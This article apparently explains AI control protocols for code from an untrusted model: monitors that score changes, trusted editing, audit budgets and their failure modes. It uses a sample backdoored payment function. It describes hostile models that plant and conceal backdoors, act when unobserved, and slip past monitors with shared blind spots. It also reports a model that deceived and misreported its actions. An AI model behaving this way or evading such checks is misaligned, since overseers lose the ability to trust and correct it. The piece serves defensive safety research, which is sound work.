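# AI control protocols for code that an untrusted model writes or divides into units

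## Using code from a model that may not be trustworthy

AI control is a field of AI safety research on getting useful work out of an AI model that might be working against the people who use it. Much other safety research aims to make the model itself trustworthy. Control researchers instead assume the worst about the model's intentions and look for checks and restrictions that would keep the damage small if they were right. Software is a natural place to try this because developers already use a lot of code from models and can inspect it before running it.

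A control protocol, the field's basic tool, is a fixed procedure for using an untrusted model, meant to stay safe even if that model is hostile. An untrusted model is a capable model whose developer cannot rule out that it would deliberately cause harm. The label describes what the developer knows, so an untrusted model may well be harmless. A protocol must be worth using even then, since few people will keep using a procedure that makes harmless code slow and expensive. "Deliberately" means that the harm has an aim, with the model choosing where and when to act and concealing what it has done, much as a human saboteur would. The word does not imply that the model is conscious.

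Suppose a company wants a function (a named piece of a program that takes some inputs and returns an answer) that approves payments below $1,000 and holds the rest for a manager. A careless programmer might introduce a bug by writing the comparison so that the function also approves a payment of exactly $1,000. A backdoor is code put in on purpose that makes a program misbehave under conditions its author chose. For example, the function might treat every payee correctly except one, and approve payments of any size to that payee's account.

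Testing works well against accidental faults but much less well against deliberate ones. A tester who tries the limit and amounts on either side of it will find the bug within minutes. The backdoored function will pass those same tests unless somebody happens to try the right account, and whoever wrote the backdoor could choose an account that no tester was likely to try.

### More code than people can read

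A person who read the function would probably notice the exception, at least in a function of five lines, but the volume of code makes such careful reading hard to sustain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how far the company has automated its own work, reports that as of May 2026 Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, or added to the shared code it builds on. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. It is probably an underestimate, because the attribution has gaps and automatic generators, rather than people, produced some of the remaining lines.

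The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Quantity is still the relevant measure here, since a reviewer has to read the lines whatever their quality. Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck.

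Those figures come from one company and describe its own product. A broader sample shows a smaller rise in output and the same pressure on review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all. Coding agents, which carry out long programming tasks with little supervision, raised the number of lines added by 30% and the number of pull requests (bundles of changes submitted for review) by 23%. The estimated effect on completed work was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out a gain larger than 12%. Reviews took longer, drew more comments, and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. This is encouraging in one respect, because it means reviewers in these firms were still raising objections.

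Reviewers may not read as closely as before. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the end of the study period, 17% of their merged pull requests showed traceable use of AI to write code. People reviewed those somewhat less often than the rest, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. There is therefore little sign here that reviewers approve AI code without proper scrutiny. However, attention to all code fell, with reviewers leaving fewer comments per thousand changed lines whether people or AI had written them. This is consistent with Chen and Stratton's seemingly opposite finding if changes have grown, since a longer change can draw more comments in total but fewer per line.

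A reviewer can also read a change without understanding it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that only 26% of 377 surveyed engineers and engineering leaders were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of automated code review sponsored the survey and has an interest in the result, so the exact percentage may be unreliable.

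Control researchers assume that people can closely read only a small, fixed number of code changes, called the audit budget. Suppose the payments company merges 1,000 changes a week and its engineers can audit 20 of them. If they pick at random, a single backdoored change has a 2% chance of being audited, and the auditor must then recognise the backdoor. Hiring more reviewers raises that chance only in proportion, so doubling the staff brings it to 4%. Choosing the 20 changes better could help far more, provided that something other than a human reader can choose them.

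### Why the developer cannot vouch for the model

Unread code would be less of a worry if developers could show that their models were trustworthy, but they cannot yet do this for the most capable ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes what more than 100 contributors from 13 countries regard as the open problems. One possible approach is mathematical proof, but the Consensus holds that current methods cannot provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. The other is testing, but models can now often detect that they are being tested, and a model that behaved well only when it detected a test would still have a clean test record.

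Testing still turns up problems. In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. OpenAI had planned to offer the model in Codex, its coding product.

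Neither fault amounts to planting a backdoor, and OpenAI's tests caught both. But if a model misreports its own actions, its users can't rely on the easiest check, which is to ask the model what its code does. Withholding the model from the public doesn't remove the risk either. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* notes that many of the publicly known security incidents with AI agents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never planned to release. An AI developer's own engineers are often the first people who want code from a new model, before anyone can vouch for it.

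### Why it takes two models

Most control protocols add a second, trusted model, usually a weaker one, that its developer is confident would not deliberately cause harm. This trust covers only intent, so a trusted model may still write bugs or miss a backdoor in code it reads.

The trusted model is usually the weaker one because sabotage takes ability. To get a backdoor into the payments system, a model has to write code that does the job, make the backdoor look innocent, and judge when it can act unobserved. If a model fails at this even when its developer instructs it to try, and there is no sign that it is holding back, then it is probably not doing it in secret. Test results are also stronger evidence when a model cannot tell a test from ordinary work. Both arguments weaken as models improve, starting with the best model available. The developer is then left with a strong model it cannot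 vouch for and an older or smaller one it can mostly trust.

Neither model is enough alone. The trusted model could write the payment function, which is trivial, but perhaps not the system around it, which has to handle refunds, several currencies and thousands of simultaneous requests. If it could, nobody would need the untrusted model. A developer who uses only the trusted model is therefore safe but doesn't get the work done, while one who uses the untrusted model unchecked gets the work done but takes on the whole risk. A control protocol is worth having if it keeps most of the untrusted model's usefulness and removes most of the danger, so a fair assessment has to measure both.

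A strong model cannot be relied on to catch its own sabotage, because a model hostile enough to plant a backdoor could also approve it. Yet in the survey that Kerner reports, 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Review by a strong model is a sensible precaution against honest mistakes. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes at Anthropic before they merge, and the company's retrospective analysis found that such a reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs were slips by human engineers, so the result is not evidence that review would catch sabotage by the reviewing model.

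The Singapore Consensus lists the alternative, in which people and "relatively trusted weaker systems" together monitor a smarter system that they do not trust, among its research frontiers. It warns that the alignment of the overseeing AI, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, "is itself unverified", and that this matters more as developers hand more of their internal safety oversight to AI. Trust in the weaker system is only relative because it is a judgement made on limited evidence, and a protocol inherits any mistake in that judgement. If the judgement is wrong, the payments company is left with whatever its engineers catch in 20 changes out of 1,000.

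The same document contains an objection to research on overseeing systems smarter than the overseer, which is that such methods could also help developers push capabilities beyond what people can reliably monitor, and so make matters worse. The objection has some force against control protocols. If a protocol works today, developers could cite that as a reason to use a stronger model tomorrow, which would leave the same trusted model further behind. The objection is strongest against treating a protocol as permanent. But developers are already merging model-written code in bulk, and without a protocol they may realistically not check it at all.

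### Three ways to combine them

In trusted monitoring, a trusted model gives each of the untrusted model's code changes a suspicion score, which is higher when a backdoor seems more likely. People then review the highest-scoring changes. For example, a payment function that mentions one particular account should score higher than a function that only compares an amount with a limit. If engineers read the 20 highest-scoring changes each week, the first function should be among them.

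In trusted editing, the trusted model rewrites suspicious code before anyone uses it. It would delete the odd exception in the payment function and keep the comparison, without having to decide whether the exception was sabotage. It might also delete an exception that the company wanted, such as one for its own payroll account.

In factored decomposition, one model, the decomposer, divides the task into units. A unit is a piece of code, usually a function, that a model can write and a checker can check separately. Other model calls, the implementers, write the units from the decomposer's descriptions, and the developer joins the results. For the payments task, one unit might convert the amount to dollars, another might look up the limit, and a third might compare the two numbers. The implementer of the third unit doesn't see which account will receive the money, so it has little to base a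 backdoor on. However, units that look sound separately can still cause harm when combined.

A developer can use more than one of these at once. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call this defence in depth. Every safeguard has limitations, including monitoring, so developers layer several in the hope that one works where another fails. The layers add more protection when they fail on different occasions. Suppose that two checks each miss one backdoor in ten. If their misses are independent, one backdoor in a hundred gets past both. But if the same trusted model does the scoring and the editing, and the same blind spot causes both misses, the figure stays close to one in ten. Bengio and colleagues also note that attacks designed to break each layer in turn can defeat several layers, so a developer facing a hostile model should not count on the one-in-a-hundred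 figure.

Researchers have run control experiments in which one model attempts sabotage and a protocol has to stop it. The results appear here only in general terms, without an account of how any attack worked, which would help attackers as much as defenders. The technical detail comes from research on code review, code generation, program verification and measurement.

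## A trusted model scores the code and people read what it flags

In trusted monitoring, a trusted model chooses which code people read, and people make the final judgement. Researchers call this model the monitor. At the payments company, it tries to pick the 20 of 1,000 weekly changes that are most likely to contain a backdoor.

First the untrusted model submits a change. The monitor reads it together with a description of the task and returns a suspicion score. A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next, so a simple way to get a score is to ask it a yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities of the two answers. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, used this method among others to look for security flaws in model-written programs. They asked a model whether a program contained a vulnerability and computed

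P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

which comes to 0.75 if the model finds "yes" three times as likely as "no". A monitor would ask about backdoors instead. The researchers also blanked out the comments in each program, because a comment claiming that a line prevents some attack might lead the model to judge the claim and not the code. That precaution matters more in trusted monitoring, where the author of the comments may be hostile.

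The company then compares the score with a threshold. A person reads each change that scores above it before the change merges, and the rest merge unread. To set the threshold, the company can choose the score that only 2% of its last few thousand changes exceeded. It could instead rank each week's changes on Friday and read the top 20, but then every change would have to wait until Friday. A fixed threshold avoids the wait but flags too many changes in some weeks and too few in others. The company also needs to reset the threshold whenever it switches to a new untrusted model, because the new model's code may generally score higher or lower.

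The person who reads a flagged change approves it, sends it back for repair or, if they find a backdoor, raises the alarm. After an alarm, the company would presumably stop using the untrusted model and review the code it had already merged.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose that over ten weeks the untrusted model submits 10,000 changes, of which 10 are backdoored, and that people can read 200. The monitor flags 6 of the 10 backdoored changes and 194 of the other 9,990. (All these numbers are invented. The 9,990 are sound only in the sense that they contain no backdoor, and some of them will have ordinary bugs.)

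| | Flagged and read | Merged unread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound | 194 | 9,796 | 9,990 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of backdoored changes that the monitor flags (6 out of 10, or 60%). The false-positive rate is the share of sound changes that it flags (194 out of 9,990, or about 1.9%). Precision is the share of flagged changes that are backdoored (6 out of 200, or 3%).

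The base rate, the share of all changes that are backdoored, is one in a thousand here. A monitor that flags most backdoored changes and fewer than one in fifty sound ones still sends readers mostly harmless code. Sound changes outnumber backdoored ones by 999 to 1, so they make up 97% of what it flags. A flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that a change is backdoored from 0.1% to 3%.

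Nobody knows the base rate of backdoors in advance. With one backdoor in 10,000 changes, the same monitor would have a precision of about 0.3%. If the untrusted model is harmless, precision is zero, and engineers will read about 200 flagged changes every ten weeks without finding one. A working protocol could produce this result for years, and the engineers would find it hard to stay alert.

Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. To find the other four backdoors, the company would have to read further down the ranking, and they could be anywhere among the remaining 9,800 changes. Because the company can audit only 200 changes, the monitor can flag at most about 2% of sound changes, so the useful measure of a monitor is its true-positive rate at that false-positive rate. A monitor that does well on average across all thresholds may still do poorly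 at this one.

### One backdoor or ten

Suppose also that readers recognise 90% of the backdoors they see. The protocol then catches any one backdoored change with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. With random auditing, the probability would be 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, so the monitor makes the same number of engineers thirty times as likely to catch the change.

If the catches are independent, the chance that all ten backdoors get through is 0.46¹⁰, or about 0.0004, so the protocol catches at least one with probability about 0.9996. Random auditing would catch at least one with probability about 0.17.

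Which figure matters depends on the harm. If a single backdoor could empty the company's bank account overnight, the relevant figure is the 0.54 chance of catching a given backdoor, which isn't very reassuring. Other harms accumulate, as when many backdoors each divert a small amount from a different kind of payment. The 0.9996 chance of catching at least one is then more relevant, because one catch gives the company a reason to stop using the model and search for the rest. Some damage may still come first, since on these assumptions an average of 0.85 backdoored changes would merge before the first catch.

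This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which there are good reasons to doubt. The ten changes come from one model, which may use the same idea in all of them, and one monitor scores them all. If the monitor fails to recognise that idea, it will miss all ten. In the extreme case, where the monitor flags either all ten or none, the chance of catching at least one falls from 0.9996 to about 0.6. If the readers also recognise either all of them or none, it falls to 0.54, the same as the chance of catching a single backdoor. A hostile model might also submit only one backdoor, or wait for a task where it expected to escape notice. The 60% would then overstate the monitor's chances, since it is an average over changes that the model did not choose for their chance of escaping notice.

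### How closely people read

The 90% for human readers may also be too high. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 they trained to write critiques of code, both caught substantially more hidden bugs than human contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. Contractors from the same pool were paid to hide the subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and were asked to check that a model critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

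The researchers blame this mainly on the contractors' shorter reviews, and then on gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries. People who audit flagged changes would have an advantage over these reviewers, because the monitor's output can show them what looked suspicious. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone. But the monitor may be right to flag a change for the wrong reason, and auditors would then start looking in the wrong place. At 50 minutes each, 200 audits would take about 167 hours, and real changes are often much longer than the snippets in this experiment.

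Everyday review is often lighter than this. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in popular GitHub projects. It found no recorded review for 61% of them and reviews only by AI agents for another 23%. People had visibly taken part in the remaining 16%, though the true share is probably higher because a maintainer can read a change and approve it without comment. People don't seem to neglect agents' code in particular. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in 30% of those by agents and 31% of those by humans. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix something or rerun the tests, compared with fewer than 2% on pull requests by humans.

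Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, used the same collection, which runs from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, to study whether people take more care over security. They identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents. The median one took 3.9 hours to close, compared with about seven minutes for the agents' other pull requests. Seven minutes leaves little time for close reading, but OpenAI's Codex opened about two thirds of the collection, and a developer working with Codex may have read the code before opening the pull request. One project also supplied more than a quarter of the collection.

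Maintainers merged 61.5% of the agents' security-related pull requests, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests and 79.2% of the security-related ones that humans wrote in the same projects. Size explains much of the gap between the agents' two groups, which disappears among pull requests with short or medium-length descriptions and shrinks to about seven points among those with long ones. The difference in closing time depends less on size. Even among pull requests with long descriptions, the agents' security-related ones took 16.5 hours to close, compared with 5.7 hours for the others.

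So reviewers can slow down when they have a reason to. Here the reason was usually visible in the title or description, which is where the researchers searched for it, and a backdoor may well be in a change whose description gives no such reason. A second study, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code, though more rounds don't necessarily mean closer reading. None of these reviewers was auditing flagged changes under a control protocol, so the figures can't show whether 90% is right. But they do suggest that a company can't assume it will get careful audits just because it asks for review.

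### OpenAI's automated reviewer

CriticGPT was a research model that read short snippets and could not look at the rest of a program. OpenAI later built a reviewer for everyday use and trained it as part of the models behind Codex. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this reviewer. By October 2025 it handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and Trębacz said in a talk of the same title that it reviewed every pull request in the company's internal repositories. It is the best-documented example of a model checking model-written code at scale, although the account comes from the company that sells it.

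Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make comments that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, and C_saved is the loss that the developer avoids if the comment is right. C_verification is the effort of checking the comment, which the developer spends in either case, and C_false alarm is the further damage if the comment is wrong. Suppose that catching a bug saves ten hours, checking a comment takes half an hour, and the trust lost through a false alarm is equivalent to losing another hour. The comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 14% chance of being right. Checking can take longer. Trębacz recalls first thinking that a comment on her code was wrong, then taking an hour to find out that it was right.

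Most earlier automated reviewers saw only the diff (the lines a change adds or removes) and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but the reviewer can't see how the change interacts with the rest of the program. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository (all of the project's code) and let it run code, the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved it further. A monitor would probably benefit in the same way. For example, if a diff adds an exception for one account number to a payment function, the monitor may be able to learn from the repository that the number belongs to the company's own payroll account.

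The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. The author changes the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Comments may be less accurate on Codex's code, or people may care less about improving code they did not write. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) makes the general point that a change in response to a comment doesn't prove that the comment was right or that the change fixed the problem. The seven-point gap is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer's skill differs between the two kinds of code.

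In a separate experiment, OpenAI's researchers took problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and varied how much reasoning the new reviewer could do before answering. It still found a large share of the serious problems with a small fraction of the computation that had gone into writing the code. More computation mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. But as the researchers cut the reasoning budget, recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. That is a drawback for running a monitor with a small reasoning budget over every change, because the monitor would be reading model-written code. The test included only problems that somebody had already found, so it doesn't show how many others the reviewer misses at any budget.

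### Why a good code reviewer is not yet a trusted monitor

Trębacz and colleagues accepted a modest loss of recall in OpenAI's reviewer to gain precision, because developers stop using a tool that bothers them with false alarms. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Ferdous, 2026) found that for 12 of 13 automated reviewers, less than 60% of the feedback on average counted as useful signal. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that reviews of agents' pull requests tend to focus on style over deeper concerns.

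A monitor has to strike a different balance. In the invented example, only 3% of its flags are right. If they were comments about ordinary bugs, OpenAI's formula would rule them out, because with the figures above each would have an expected value of 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.97, a loss of more than an hour. But if catching a backdoor would save the company 10,000 hours, the same flag is worth almost 300 hours. The monitor can then raise as many flags as people have time to read.

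A company therefore also can't treat a lack of comments from the reviewer as a low suspicion score. A reviewer that comments only when it is fairly sure won't comment on a change that it finds 5% likely to be harmful, although that change might belong near the top of the monitor's list. But OpenAI can instruct the same model to report either only the most certain and critical problems or as many as it can find. OpenAI also favours recall in the automated checks that it uses to train its coding models, where no developer has to read the false alarms.

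The other difference is that the reviewer and the writer are the same underlying model, which is harder to fix with instructions. If Codex were hostile, the reviewer might share its aims. Even if it were not, the two could share blind spots, and the model may miss the same flaw in review that it missed while writing.

Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs of the model learning to evade its own checks but have no clean way to measure this. They compare how often the reviewer finds useful problems in Codex's code and in human-written code, and so far they consider it similarly effective on both. This is a weak test for sabotage because the count leaves out any problem the reviewer fails to report.

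There is some evidence that models can see faults in code they have just written. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave 89 vulnerable programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. An automated solver had proved each program vulnerable by finding an input that would trigger the flaw. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (79%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its own, Llama 3.3 70B 14 of 17, Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 of 18, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 of 19 and GPT-4o 12 of 18.

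These models could evidently recognize security flaws that they had failed to avoid when writing the programs, so it is worthwhile to ask a model to review its own work. But the experiment included no secure programs, so it gives a true-positive rate without a false-positive rate. A model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%, and Mistral Large's perfect record could partly reflect a tendency to do that. The models are also old, and Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose tool found the vulnerabilities. Even without these problems, the experiment tested only accidental flaws, and a model that readily reports those may still conceal a backdoor.

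### Accidental flaws in the same queue

Accidental security flaws are common even in code that works. Rahman and colleagues collected 899 programming tasks, each with one set of tests for whether the program works and another for whether it is secure. A program that stores passwords, for example, might work correctly but scramble them in a way that an attacker can easily reverse. Among working programs by 11 open-weight models, 24% to 60% failed a security test, depending on the model. The share was 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the researchers tested those two on only 80 of the tasks. Two coding agents built on small models left about a third of their working programs insecure.

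The tasks were security-sensitive, so ordinary code should have fewer vulnerabilities. Suppose only 1,000 of the 10,000 changes resemble those tasks. If 6% to 8% of those changes had accidental vulnerabilities, the untrusted model would still write 60 to 80 vulnerabilities by accident, alongside its 10 backdoors. If the monitor flagged the accidental ones at the same 60% rate, they would take up 36 to 48 of the 200 audits. At the open-weight models' rates they would take up at least 144, and at the top of that range they would exceed the whole audit budget. The company would then have to raise its threshold, and would miss any backdoor that looked no worse than a typical mistake.

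Reviewing code flagged for accidental vulnerabilities is useful because the company will want to fix them, but it takes time away from catching sabotage. Telling the monitor to ignore accidental vulnerabilities would save some of that time only if the monitor could distinguish them from deliberate ones.

The trusted model may fail even to find the flaws. Rahman and colleagues compared several detectors at settings where each raised a false alarm on 12% of secure programs. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, flagged 21% of the insecure programs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much smaller open-weight model, flagged 27% with the yes-or-no score and 32% with a method called audit pressure. Audit pressure shows the model a finished program twice, asking first for a security review and then for a style review, and measures how likely the model is to copy each piece of the code unchanged. A line scores highly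 if the model is likely to copy it in the style review but not in the security review.

A small model could match or beat a much stronger one at this, which is encouraging for trusted monitoring because trusted models are usually the weaker ones. The absolute rates are less encouraging. In the invented example, a 12% false-positive rate would produce about 1,200 false alarms when the company can do only 200 audits. At the 2% rate that the company can handle, the detectors would catch even fewer flaws. The task is difficult partly because some of the tests check for requirements that it never stated. A backdoor might also be easier to see than these flaws, because a special exception for one account is visible in the code, while many of these flaws consist of a missing check. But nobody was trying to hide the flaws in this study.

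The task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the model that wrote the program explained only 6%. A monitor that ranks every change on one scale may therefore mostly flag changes made for risky tasks. Rahman and colleagues avoid this by comparing only programs written for the same task. A company could set separate thresholds for different kinds of work, but it would then have to decide how to divide the audit budget between them.

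Accidental flaws also make it hard to tell whether a model meant to write insecure code. Honest mistakes can recur from one attempt to the next. For 86% of the insecure working programs, every other working program by the same model for the same task and at the same setting was insecure too. A model that makes the same dangerous omission every time may simply have learned to write code that way. If honest models leave out a particular check 70 times for every time a hostile one leaves it out on purpose, its absence is very weak evidence that the model is hostile.

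This may not matter much for the single backdoor that could empty the account, because repairing the flaw prevents the harm whatever the intent, and a trusted model might even rewrite the code. It matters more for the 0.9996, which was reassuring because one catch would lead the company to stop using the model and search its earlier work. But an engineer who finds a missing check will probably fix it, record it as a bug and move on.

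## A trusted model edits the code before it is used

Trusted editing doesn't have to wait for an engineer, so the payments company can use it on many more changes than its people have time to read. First the untrusted model writes a program. The trusted model, here called the editor, is given the task description and the program and told to keep what the task needs and remove or rewrite the rest. The company then tests the edited program and, if it passes, merges it and discards the original. The tests should come from the company or the trusted model, because an untrusted model could write a test that requires the code the editor should remove.

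### Editing the payment function

Suppose the untrusted model submits this function:

```
def decide(amount, account):
    if account == "4471":
        return "approve"
    if amount < 1000:
        return "approve"
    return "hold"
```

The task mentions only the $1,000 limit, not account 4471, so the editor deletes the first branch (the first "if" and the line beneath it). The company's tests, which use $999, $1,000 and $1,001 with a few ordinary accounts, still pass.

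The tests passed both with and without the branch, so they don't check for anything it did. They don't show whether the branch was a backdoor or whether the function is now safe. If 4471 is the payroll account and the task didn't mention it, removing the branch could disrupt payroll even though the tests still pass.

An editor can remove a backdoor only if it notices it or happens to rewrite the code that contains it. Suppose the function also rounded amounts in a harmful way before comparing them with the limit. An editor that only deleted the odd branch would leave the rounding in place. An editor that rewrote the whole comparison from the task description would probably remove the rounding, even if it hadn't noticed the problem. Rewriting more of the code therefore gives some protection against backdoors that the editor can't recognise, but it also creates more chances to break the program.

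Editing by itself also doesn't alert anyone to an attack. If the editor deletes a backdoor and the tests pass, the company avoids the harm but may keep using the model that wrote the backdoor. Keeping a record of the deleted code and having people read some of it would help, though this takes time from the audit budget.

### Editing everything or only what looks suspicious

The company can edit every change, or only those with suspicion scores above a threshold. Suppose that 90% of unedited programs work and 80% of edited ones do. (These figures are invented, as are the others in this calculation.) If the company edits a tenth of its programs, the share that work is

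0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 89%

and if it edits all of them, the share is 80%. Over 10,000 changes, editing a tenth costs 100 working programs and editing everything costs 1,000.

Suppose 10 of the 10,000 changes are backdoored, 8 of those are in the most suspicious tenth, and the editor removes three quarters of the backdoors it is given. On average, editing only that tenth removes 6 backdoors, and editing everything removes 7.5. Editing everything therefore removes 1.5 more backdoors but leaves the company with 900 fewer working programs. That tradeoff might be reasonable for code that moves money but probably isn't for an internal dashboard.

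A less wasteful option is to have people read the 200 most suspicious changes and the trusted model edit the next 800. If, as before, 6 of the first 200 changes are backdoored and people have a 90% chance of recognising each, they catch 5.4 on average. The trusted model's edits remove another 1.5 backdoors on average but break 80 working programs.

All of this assumes that suspicious programs work as often as the others, both before and after editing. They may not, because a monitor can flag mostly changes made for risky tasks, and those changes may be harder to edit. Selective editing also depends on the monitor, because a backdoor with a low suspicion score reaches the editor only if every program is edited.

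### When an edit breaks the tests

Restoring the original program after a failed edit would defeat the purpose of editing, because any code too tangled for the editor to change safely would merge unedited. A hostile model could then avoid the edits by writing tangled code.

The company can still refuse the edit. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) trains a repair model with a "do no harm" rule, which gives no reward for a repair that breaks any test the original program passed. A company could apply the same rule to edits, as long as it follows each refusal with another attempt, human review or a fresh program. One further attempt is usually worthwhile, since *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that the first round of repair brought the largest gain for every model it tested.

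*Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) measured how often repairs break working software. ChatGPT-5 looked for security flaws in web applications that ChatGPT had written, and repaired those it found. Each application had passed its functional tests before the repairs. Cheng reran those tests afterward, along with tests that tried to exploit the flaws.

When the model repaired the code for one requirement at a time, its first attempt passed both the security and functional tests in 9 of 15 cases. In four of the other six, it broke something the functional tests check. Within four rounds, 13 of the 15 passed both. Whole applications were harder to repair: the JavaScript one passed on the first attempt and the Python one on the third, but the PHP one never did. From the second round on, the exploits against the PHP application failed, but so did every functional test. An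 exploit can fail because the program no longer runs, so edited code needs both kinds of test.

Repairs to single files were the most successful, with 17 of 20 working on the first attempt and the rest by the third. The smaller scope may not be the only reason, because in these repairs the researcher also told the model which flaw to fix and gave it the exploit test. A trusted editor looking for an unknown backdoor would have neither kind of help.

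### Finding the problem is harder than fixing it

The closest thing to a comparison of editing arrangements comes from Sabir, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?*. They tested ten ways of combining models on two sets of security-sensitive tasks, one with 112 tasks and the other with 106. Some of the designs also used CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of flaw without running it. CodeQL also judged the final code. These are the shares it found secure in six of the designs:

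| Design | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes, with no repair | about 48% | about 79% |
| One model looks for flaws and patches them | 61% | 77% |
| Several models cross-check the code | 71% | 79% |
| CodeQL finds flaws and GPT-4o patches them | 78–82% | 87–94% |
| Several models write, CodeQL selects, several models patch | 96% | 94% |
| The previous design plus cross-checking between models | 97% | 99% |

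The design in the second row is the most like trusted editing, because a model has to find the flaws as well as fix them. It gained 13 points on one set of tasks and lost about a point on the other. The designs with CodeQL did much better, partly because CodeQL identified what the models needed to fix. But they also had an advantage in the scoring, because CodeQL was also used to score the repairs.

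Sabir and colleagues did not test whether the repaired programs still worked, although lost functionality is the most important drawback of trusted editing. A patch that deleted most of a program could therefore have counted as secure. The code also came from small or old models, and GPT-4o, which patched it, was stronger than they were, whereas in trusted editing the editor is usually the weaker model.

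When tested one at a time, the models correctly patched about 70% of 59 flaws that CodeQL had already identified, but they were poor at finding flaws, with precision and recall no higher than about 0.35. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) found a similar gap with newer models and a different kind of problem, code that breaks a project's rules. Working alone, Anthropic's Haiku model made a successful repair in 26% of runs, Sonnet in 46% and Fable in 45%. With a list of findings from outside, the rates rose to 69%, 90% and 93%. A cheaper model with the list therefore did far better than a stronger one without it, which is encouraging for trusted editing.

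The findings helped most where the rule couldn't be learned from the code. For example, a model can see a special branch for account 4471 but can't tell from the code whether the company wants it. Where the problem was visible in the code, the three models working alone each repaired 14 or 15 of 15, and Haiku did worse with the findings (11 of 15).

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models correct and faulty programs and asked whether each met its requirement. Some faulty programs contained excess logic, or code that should not have been there, which is the kind of fault most like a backdoor. When the models correctly rejected these programs, their explanations named the wrong kind of fault 55% of the time, compared with 17% for programs with missing logic. An editor that makes this mistake might add code around an unwanted branch instead of removing it.

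### What edits do to sound code

Nearly all the code an editor receives will contain no backdoor, so the main drawback of editing is its effect on sound programs. In Jin and Chen's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26% of the correct programs in one benchmark when asked for a yes or no, and 36% when also asked to explain and fix any fault. Across the five models tested, 14% of the explanations for wrong rejections cited a requirement that nobody had stated. An editor gets a similar request, so it will probably change some code that had nothing wrong with it.

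*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) measures how often repair breaks correct work, though for formal specifications rather than ordinary programs. Repair broke 11.8% of the correct specifications when a language model diagnosed the faults, which was more than it fixed, and 1.3% when a fixed procedure diagnosed them. If editing broke 11.8% of working programs and fixed none, the invented 90% would fall to about 79%, so a ten-point loss is plausible. At 1.3%, editing every program would lower it by only about one point.

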